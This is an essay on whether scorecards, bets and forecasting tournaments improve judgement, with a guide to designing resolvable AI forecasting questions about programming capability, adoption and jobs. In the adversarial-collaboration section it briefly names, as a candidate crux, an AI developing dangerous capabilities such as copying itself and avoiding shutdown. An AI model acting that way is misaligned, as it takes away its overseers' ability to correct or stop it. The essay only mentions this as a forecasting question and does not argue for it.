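Publishing a forecast adds an audience, which can help or harm. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to others. People thought more self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience with unknown views and an interest in accuracy. Under other conditions, accountability often had no effect or made biases worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability nearly always changes how people make decisions, "but it's not always good".

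Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested three ways people respond to being held accountable. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view. Those who don't know tend to anticipate objections. Those who have already committed themselves to a position put their effort into defending it.

A public prediction can produce all three responses. Forecasters who know that readers will check their predictions, and that agreeing with anyone won't improve the result, should think more carefully. But a commentator with thousands of subscribers usually knows what they want to hear, and may predict accordingly. Once the predictions are public, the forecaster also has a position to defend, so the same scorecard could make someone careful before publication and defensive a year later. Gary Marcus's defence of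 his seven predictions for 2024 fits this pattern, though Ajeya Cotra's frank account of her own errors shows that it isn't inevitable.

### Accuracy or reasoning

Critics of scorecards sometimes say that people should answer for their reasoning rather than their results, since bad luck can make a well-argued forecast wrong. Many psychologists had also favoured accountability for reasoning, because pressure for results can make people anxious and reluctant to abandon a failing plan. The Good Judgment Project tested the idea with 1,850 people and 137 questions in the fourth year of the tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015.

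The researchers gave everyone in the main experiment the same training, then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, reasoning, or an equal mix of the two. Half of the reasoning score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from outside forecasters, who rated written explanations without seeing the writers' names or probabilities. These raters could also change their own forecasts after reading an explanation.

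| What people received scores for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.140 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.150 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 10.6% |
| Nothing | 0.205 | No data |

People who were scored on accuracy did best. The difference between the accuracy and reasoning groups was about 0.009 for individuals, much smaller than for group averages. The two groups started out level, and the accuracy group pulled ahead on later questions, as we would expect if people were learning from their results.

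The last row is the closest these experiments come to testing scoring itself, and its large gap suggests that scoring helps. But some of the gap may reflect who joined each group. The researchers warn that they didn't randomly assign people to the group without scores, which had easier entry requirements. That group also received no training, though this probably matters less, because in a separate comparison, training made no significant difference to the average forecasts of people who received accuracy scores.

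People scored for their reasoning became slightly worse forecasters, but their explanations changed raters' minds more often. Those changes improved the rater's forecast 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from, so people scored for reasoning helped their readers more often. This is a good reason to judge separately whether scoring improves forecasters and whether it improves public argument. A writer who explains AI well may be useful to the public even if a worse explainer makes better forecasts.

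### How much of this applies to AI?

People who received accuracy scores in the fourth-year experiment got results about three times a month. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and covered wars, elections and economies around the world. People who answer short-term AI questions on Metaculus can get similar practice, although they learn less from each result when the same cause affects many of the outcomes.

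Yearly lists and long bets give forecasters far fewer predictions to be scored on than the tournament did. The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year, so it would need almost 14 years to make as many as the tournament offered in ten months. Caplan's bet on his exams takes six years to produce one result.

With so few results, people can easily learn the wrong lesson. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament began estimating the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, based on how often such events had happened, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams did worse on this question than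 untrained people working alone, with a Brier score of 0.72 against 0.66 on the scale used here. One such result hardly affects an average over 199 questions, but someone whose whole record was a bet on that question might have concluded that training makes forecasts worse.

### Do audiences reward accuracy?

Tetlock's earlier study of political experts shows why public debate might need scores. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, sums up its results with a line from the screenwriter William Goldman, "nobody knows anything". Tetlock also found that the more famous experts tended to be less accurate, perhaps because journalists prefer people who explain everything with one big idea, or because fame encourages experts to make bolder claims.

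In either case, experts could become famous without being accurate, but their audiences had no scores to consult. So the finding doesn't show that people would ignore a good record if they could see one. A public scorecard might help just by making records easy to find.

A forecaster can also explain away a bad record. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, hoped that tournaments would improve debates, but noted that experts often defend a failed forecast by saying that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Both defences are sometimes true. For example, the State of AI Report correctly predicted that chips would become central to the US–China trade war, but its prediction was a few years too early. Resolution criteria prevent such a defence from changing the grade, though readers may still accept it.

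### Do tournaments moderate opinions?

People who have to put a probability on an event must consider how the other side could be right. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes predicted this would make them less extreme, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018). They recruited people for a tournament lasting several months and randomly assigned some to a control group that made no forecasts, Harford explains. One question was whether Donald Trump would announce in his first 100 days that the US was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters had more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to see their opponents as extremists.

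This is the most direct evidence that forecasting can improve political argument, but the comparison may be biased. Good Judgment summarises it as a comparison of non-forecasters with participants who "actively engaged" in forecasting. People who stuck with the tournament may have been more open-minded than those who lost interest, and random assignment would not correct for that difference.

The other weakness is that moderate views aren't always more accurate. Harford points out that centrism is not always a virtue, and Benjamin Todd's AI forecasts are an example. They were too low partly because he often split the difference between AI's old trend and its faster new one. A tournament that brought AI optimists and sceptics closer together would make debates calmer, but it could move either side further from the truth.

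Hearing from people who disagree may not be enough to improve forecasts either. Chen (2023), in *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, analysed an experiment in which 518 members of the public forecast climate, economic and conflict statistics, then saw what they believed were five teammates' answers. Each person was randomly assigned to see answers that were either similar to each other or diverse. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but people who saw similar answers changed their forecasts more often and later rated conservatives more warmly. The exercise took at most about 90 minutes, so it is a much weaker test than months of work in a real team. Because everyone made forecasts, the experiment can't show whether forecasting itself changes political attitudes.

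### Does money make people more honest?

Some public disagreement may reflect party loyalty rather than different beliefs. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, note that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, while Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. When the researchers offered small payments for correct answers and for "don't know" responses, the gap between the parties shrank sharply.

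This supports Caplan's argument that people retreat from exaggerated claims when they have to bet on them. In other experiments that paid small sums for accuracy, people learned too little from information that contradicted their politics, but their beliefs still moved towards the truth.

However, survey respondents have no audience to please. A commentator who wins subscribers by calling AI a fraud, or an executive who raises billions by promising superintelligence, can easily afford to lose a $500 bet. The survey questions also had known answers, so a person who was only cheering for their side could immediately give the correct one. Whether AI will stall isn't yet known, so someone who sincerely expects it to has no known correct answer to give instead, even for money. Small payments may therefore reduce insincere disagreement about AI without changing sincere disagreement.

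### Can betting change minds?

*Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) tested whether betting changes people's views on a disputed subject. In the first study, the researchers recruited 143 Americans who either firmly believed or firmly denied that the world was warming. They gave about half of them $20 each to bet on events such as the coming month's temperatures, while the rest did not bet. After about a month, the bettors were no more concerned about climate change than the others. Among the bettors, concern rose more for those who won more bets, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis of only 70 people.

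Their second study was larger and better controlled. They recruited 1,005 people with less extreme views and randomly assigned them to bet for 35 days on either the climate or sport and entertainment. The climate bettors ended up more concerned, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and slightly more supportive of action. They also did better on a test of climate knowledge, averaging 10.0 against 8.4. The assigned betting topic explained between 1% and 7% of the variation in people's final answers.

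The analysis included only the 664 people who placed at least 15 bets and wagered at least $10. This could bias the result, because people who lose interest in climate bets may differ from those who lose interest in sports bets. The researchers also didn't check whether the changes lasted.

The reason attitudes changed is also unclear. Cerf and colleagues had expected a market to work by making false beliefs costly. But in the second study, the rise in concern didn't depend on how much people won. The researchers had chosen poor thresholds, so almost all the early bets went the way a climate sceptic would have predicted, yet concern still rose. People may have changed their minds simply because they spent five weeks reading about the climate. If so, a market on AI could make people better informed, but it could also make them more worried about AI, or more impressed by it, whatever the results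 of their bets.

### What has happened in debates about AI

Scoring and betting have had mixed results in public arguments about AI. Daniel Litt conceded his bet about mathematics early, and the AI Futures Project has repeatedly adjusted its timelines after checking its scenario. But Scott Alexander and Marcus kept arguing about what Alexander's win proved.

The clearest improvement in that case came before the bet was over, when readers' protests led Alexander to withdraw his early claim of victory. Readers could compare the pictures with the terms of the bet. Without written terms, he could have kept saying he was right, and the argument might have become another dispute about what he had meant.

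Most other changes of mind are harder to credit to a bet or scorecard. AI improved so quickly that forecasters had good reason to revise their views whether or not they had money at stake. Litt, for example, could easily have changed his mind without a bet. People who publish dated predictions may also be unusually willing to admit mistakes. If so, they would revise their views more often than other commentators even if keeping a record had no effect.

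Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed their minds about AI, despite incentives to persuade each other. This is discouraging, but it shows little about the effect of scores. Being proved wrong gives forecasters a reason to reconsider, and almost all the results were still years away.

### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described here compared AI commentators who keep scorecards with similar commentators who don't. To make that comparison fairly, researchers could recruit people willing to keep a scorecard, randomly ask half of them to do so, and have everyone privately answer the same questions a year or two later. The Good Judgment Project's raters didn't see who had written an explanation or how accurate that person had been, so their reactions can't show whether a good record makes someone more persuasive. To find out, researchers could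 show readers the same article about AI with and without its author's record, and measure how much they believed it. Repeating that test with officials would show whether policymakers give more weight to better forecasters.

Such a test would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation. A course in imagining alternative scenarios improved accuracy by about that much in the Good Judgment Project's first year. Forecasting platforms could supply enough volunteers, but most of those volunteers have no subscribers to please and no company to promote. A scorecard that improved their forecasts might still do little for those of a famous commentator or a chief executive.

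## How should a scorecard, bet or question about AI be designed?

The claim "AI agents will do most junior programmers' work by the end of 2028" has a deadline, but it could still mean three different things: that agents can do the work, that employers give it to them, or that junior programmers have lost their jobs. These don't have to happen together. Bessen (2026) reported in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that employment of software developers had reached record levels after three years of AI use. The claim therefore needs separate questions about capability, adoption and employment.

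### Three questions from one claim

A question about capability could be whether METR will have reported, by 31 December 2028, a time horizon of at least 40 hours at an 80% success rate for a publicly available model. Forty hours is a working week, which should cover most tasks that a manager would give a junior programmer. A much lower threshold would be useless, because even 40 hours may be reached before the deadline. At the pace METR reported in November, the best time horizon at that success rate would grow from about three hours in May 2026 to 40 hours around June 2027. At half that pace, it would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2028.

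A yes would leave out much of a junior programmer's job, such as working out what a vague request means and dealing with colleagues' objections. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, another METR test, whose tasks are much tidier than real research on millions of lines of code. The answer also depends on which models someone tests. The RE-Bench score that decided the 2025 AI Digest question came from Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better.

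Adoption is harder to measure. The LEAP expert panel forecasts the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, based on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a Manifold question copied from LEAP's, the experts expected 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. That suggests about 11% in 2028, so a 15% threshold would require faster adoption than they expected. But the measure covers every occupation, so the answer could be yes because accountants use chatbots, even if junior programmers still write their own code. It also counts any help from AI, whereas the claim is about agents doing the work.

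The share of code that agents write would be closer to the claim, but companies decide what to disclose, and people still disagree about Amodei's 90% figure. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review became a bottleneck.

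For employment, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly figures for each occupation. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a set of crowd forecasts about American jobs, uses them to resolve its questions on software developers. The question here could be whether the US will have at least 10% fewer developers in 2028 than in 2025. The figures don't separate junior developers from senior ones, so employers could stop hiring beginners without much effect on the total. Asterisk's *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*, a magazine article that posed a similar question about 2025, used the broader category of computer and mathematical occupations. Its total hardly changes when developers get new job titles, but losses among developers are also harder to see in it.

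The probabilities in the table are invented, for a commentator who believes the claim.

| | Capability | Adoption | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if | METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for a public model | Generative AI assists at least 15% of US work hours | The US has at least 10% fewer software developers than in 2025 |
| Source | METR's published results | The St. Louis Fed study | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey |
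| Date | 31 December 2028 | Last estimate for 2028 | Figure for 2028, due in 2029 |
| Fallback | Another group that times skilled people on the same tasks | The most similar national survey | The government's household survey |
| Judge | A named software engineer with no stake in the result | A named labour economist | The same economist |
| Probability | 90% | 60% | 40% |

If the source and the fallback both disappear, the judge declares the question void. Without a fallback, a question can be lost when its source disappears, as happened to the one about OpenAI's persuasion rating.

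The three answers together are more informative than any one of them. If only the capability answer is yes, agents can do the work but employers haven't reorganised around them. Adonis da Silva, a professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers*, thinks something like this is plausible: AI could be "awesome at software development" in two years without completely replacing developers. If only the employment answer is yes, a recession is a more likely cause than AI. Someone who had asked only about jobs would have scored the claim as correct.

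A set can also expose overconfidence. If the three questions were unrelated, the commentator's probabilities would imply a 22% chance of three yeses. Even if the questions are closely linked, the chance can't be higher than 40%, the lowest of the three probabilities. So the commentator would contradict those probabilities by saying that AI will probably take over both the work and the jobs.

### Rules and their costs

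Most of the failures in existing records have a simple remedy, though none of the remedies is free.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full list at once, with a timestamp | Readers remember the hits and never see the misses | Bad predictions stay visible for years |
| State probabilities | A phrase like "serious possibility" fits either outcome | The forecaster sounds less sure than rivals |
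| Record a baseline on the same day | Easy predictions pass for skill | An hour or so of searching |
| Name an outside judge | The forecaster picks the favourable reading | A favour or a fee, and some unwelcome verdicts |
| Define partial credit | Near misses become half hits afterwards | Longer questions |
| Keep the original wording | The target moves | A badly worded question stays badly worded |
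| Log revisions | A late update passes for foresight | Bookkeeping |
| Report every verdict, including voids | The hit rate covers only the flattering part | A longer and duller yearly review |

A baseline should include the current value as well as someone else's forecast. The organisers of the AI Digest survey updated some starting figures several weeks after it opened. Epoch AI found that some people had based their SWE-bench forecasts on the old figure of 55%, although o3 had already reached about 72%.

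It is best to name the judge before anyone knows who will benefit. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants that "regularly" sell a dish made of cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the bet needed a judge to settle both. The bettors on explosive growth have also left the choice of judge for later.

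Designers should define partial credit in advance because it changes which probability a forecaster should give. Suppose a fall of 10% or more in developer jobs earns full credit and a fall of between 5% and 10% earns half. A commentator who thinks those results have chances of 40% and 20% should expect half a point on average, so under the Brier score they should report 50% rather than 40%. Adding the half credit afterwards would score a forecast of 40% on a different question from the one the commentator answered. Asking two yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold, is usually simpler.

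Forecasters can keep the original wording and still update. *Guidelines*, written for a dictionary of resolution criteria, adopts software-style version numbers, so each change gets a new number and the old versions stay online. Forecasters can treat probabilities the same way. If the commentator lowers 40% to 15% in 2028, the page should show both figures with their dates, because the later one draws on more than a year of extra evidence. The State of AI Report applies a similar rule to its grades and promises never to revise a verdict quietly.

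### How platforms write and resolve questions

Platforms have to write questions that different readers will interpret the same way. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide for users of its forecasting software, gives an ambiguous example: "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart.

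Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, plan for that source disappearing and think through borderline cases. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. The employment question would easily meet that limit, but a question about whether agents "do most" of the work probably wouldn't, because someone would have to investigate many employers. Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once it is open, and usually notes any changes it makes.

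Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* adds that a question's headline shouldn't make a stronger or weaker claim than its criteria. Surveys need this rule too. The Forecasting Research Institute overstated LEAP's headline result on rapid AI progress, going beyond what respondents had been asked, and agreed to correct its report after a reader objected in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

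The rules differ most in how they handle changes to the job categories or data a question relies on. If many software developers became "AI engineers" by 2028, Metaculus would convert the new job categories back to those of 2025. The creator of a Manifold question about American software engineers promised to keep counting them if they started calling themselves prompt engineers. If the St. Louis Fed stopped its study, LEAP would have a panel of experts choose a similar one.

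Metaculus' method requires the least judgement, but it only works if the old and new categories can be matched. A Manifold creator can respond to almost any surprise, but traders have to trust one person. LEAP's panel spreads that trust over several people but takes up their time. A lone commentator can easily copy a safeguard from an older form, Metaculus' *Question Template*, which has a space for a secondary source beside the primary one and another for a log of changes.

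### Baselines from crowds and bots

An existing crowd forecast provides a starting estimate for the employment question. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that the US would have 1.4% fewer software developers in 2027 than in 2025, and 6.7% fewer in 2030. The crowd gave a one-in-four chance of a fall of more than 6.5% by 2027, and the same chance of a fall of more than 21.9% by 2030. Drawing straight lines between the 2027 and 2030 forecasts gives roughly a 30% chance of a fall of at least 10% by 2028.

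The commentator's 40% is only a little higher than the crowd's 30%. The commentator's Brier penalty will be 0.36 if the jobs disappear and 0.16 if they don't, compared with 0.49 and 0.09 for the crowd. Either result will be weak evidence of who forecasts better.

Baselines go out of date quickly. In April 2025, the Manifold question *Will the number of people employed as software developers in the US* showed a 50% chance that US software developer employment would fall by more than 15% between 2023 and 2028. Metaculus' figures now imply less than a 25% chance of a fall that large from the 2025 level. A sceptic who used the old 50% figure as a baseline today would look much more independent-minded than they are.

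A forecasting bot can supply a baseline for a question that no crowd has answered. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus' latest comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

A commentator shouldn't average every available bot, since a team of all 274 did 12.08 points worse than the professionals. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, so the tie doesn't mean that any good bot equals any good forecaster. In the spring round, Metaculus also picked the bots after seeing which ones finished in the top ten, which nobody choosing a bot in advance can do.

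The larger problem is that the spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, resolved within months, so they show little about how well a bot can forecast 2028. Good Judgment raises the same objection in *Not So Fast*, its response to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter. It also said that language models had not equalled its forecasters in its own client work, though the sample was small.

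A bot may also be copying the crowd's forecast. *The copier line* compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had seen, and found that 442 scored worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. FutureSearch's software can also read a market price, along with the resolution criteria, date and background. A commentator who wants an independent second opinion should leave the price out. Including it will probably make the forecast more accurate, but the forecast shouldn't then count as a separate baseline from the market.

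### Precise questions and important ones

Some of the most important questions about AI can't be resolved in 15 minutes, or perhaps at all. Metaculus recommends Philip Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say for certain whether its criteria had been met. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" has trouble passing because it isn't clear what counts as a goal. "Will the US decline as a world power?" has the same problem, so Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

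Metaculus' *Labor Automation Tournament* follows this approach with 93 questions about jobs, wages, AI use and education. But the more questions there are, the easier it is to emphasise the ones that came out well, so the forecaster should say beforehand how they will combine the answers. The choice of questions also affects how widespread AI use seems. LEAP's experts expected AI to assist 18% of work hours in 2030, while the crowd on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects 52% of workers to use AI daily by then. These forecasts are compatible, since a daily user may need only a few minutes of help.

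Even a precise question can come out yes or no for an irrelevant reason. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among common failures. For example, a question about whether the government's count of software developers will fall could come out yes because officials moved some of them to another category.

Another approach is to write fewer rules. *Systematizing epistemics* discusses stating general principles at the start, along with a procedure for settling details as they come up. A judge could then decide directly whether agents do most junior programmers' work, which is what people wanted to know. But forecasters would have to predict the judge's decision as well as what happens, and a sceptic might not trust the verdict. This approach works better for a bet between people who respect the same judge than for a contest among strangers.

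Conditional questions help show how much of a predicted change forecasters attribute to AI. Metaculus asks how US employment will change if AI benchmark scores stagnate. The median forecast for 2030 is 0.9% above the 2025 level with that condition and 0.9% below it without. The gap of 1.8 points is a rough estimate of how much forecasters expect further AI progress to reduce employment. It is rough because different people answered the two questions, and because the condition may bring other changes with it. If AI stagnated because investment had collapsed, for example, the collapse would also eliminate jobs, and the gap would understate AI's effect.

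The main drawback of a conditional question is that nobody can score it if the condition fails. If stagnation has a 10% chance, a forecast conditional on stagnation has a 90% chance of never being scored.

### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together before they know the result. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it as a way for opposing scientists to settle disputes that otherwise stay open. For forecasters, the aim is to find a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind.

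The Forecasting Research Institute explains how to value a crux with an imaginary forecaster called Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, but she would stay at 3% either way, so the question is worthless as a crux for her. If an attack would raise her estimate to 10%, the absence of one should lower it to about 1.8%, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average out to her current 3%. Forecasters who say they would raise their estimate after bad news but not lower it after good news are being inconsistent.

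The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with real opponents in April and May 2023. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

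| | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

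Neither group moved far towards the other, and many participants did not attribute their changes of view to the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement. They mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about how quickly it would lead to disaster.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The institute gives a good reason not to expect much more from a single question, which is that people who knew of one that would bring them together would probably disagree less already.

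Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes in the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. Most scorecards cover these subjects because they are easy to measure. Even perfect answers to the three questions about programmers would probably do little to settle that disagreement.

The method may work better on a narrower dispute. Someone who believes the claim about programmers and someone who doubts it could each write down what they would conclude from every combination of the three answers. If three yeses would not change the sceptic's mind, the two of them learn before 2028 that they need a different test. This exercise takes an evening, whereas the institute's participants spent many hundreds of hours in total.

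### What a lone commentator should do first

The best safeguards to start with are those that can't be added once the results are known: the full list of predictions in its original wording, a probability for each prediction, and a baseline recorded the same day. The commentator can publish all three in one dated post and save a copy on a public web archive. When the predictions come due, the commentator has to report every verdict, including which predictions were ruled void.

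The next thing to add is an outside judge. A commentator who can't find one in advance can ask a critic to grade the predictions afterwards and publish the critic's grades alongside their own, as long as the original wording is available for settling disagreements. Conditional questions are worthwhile when the cause matters as much as the event. A long adversarial collaboration is better left to an institute that can pay people for their time.
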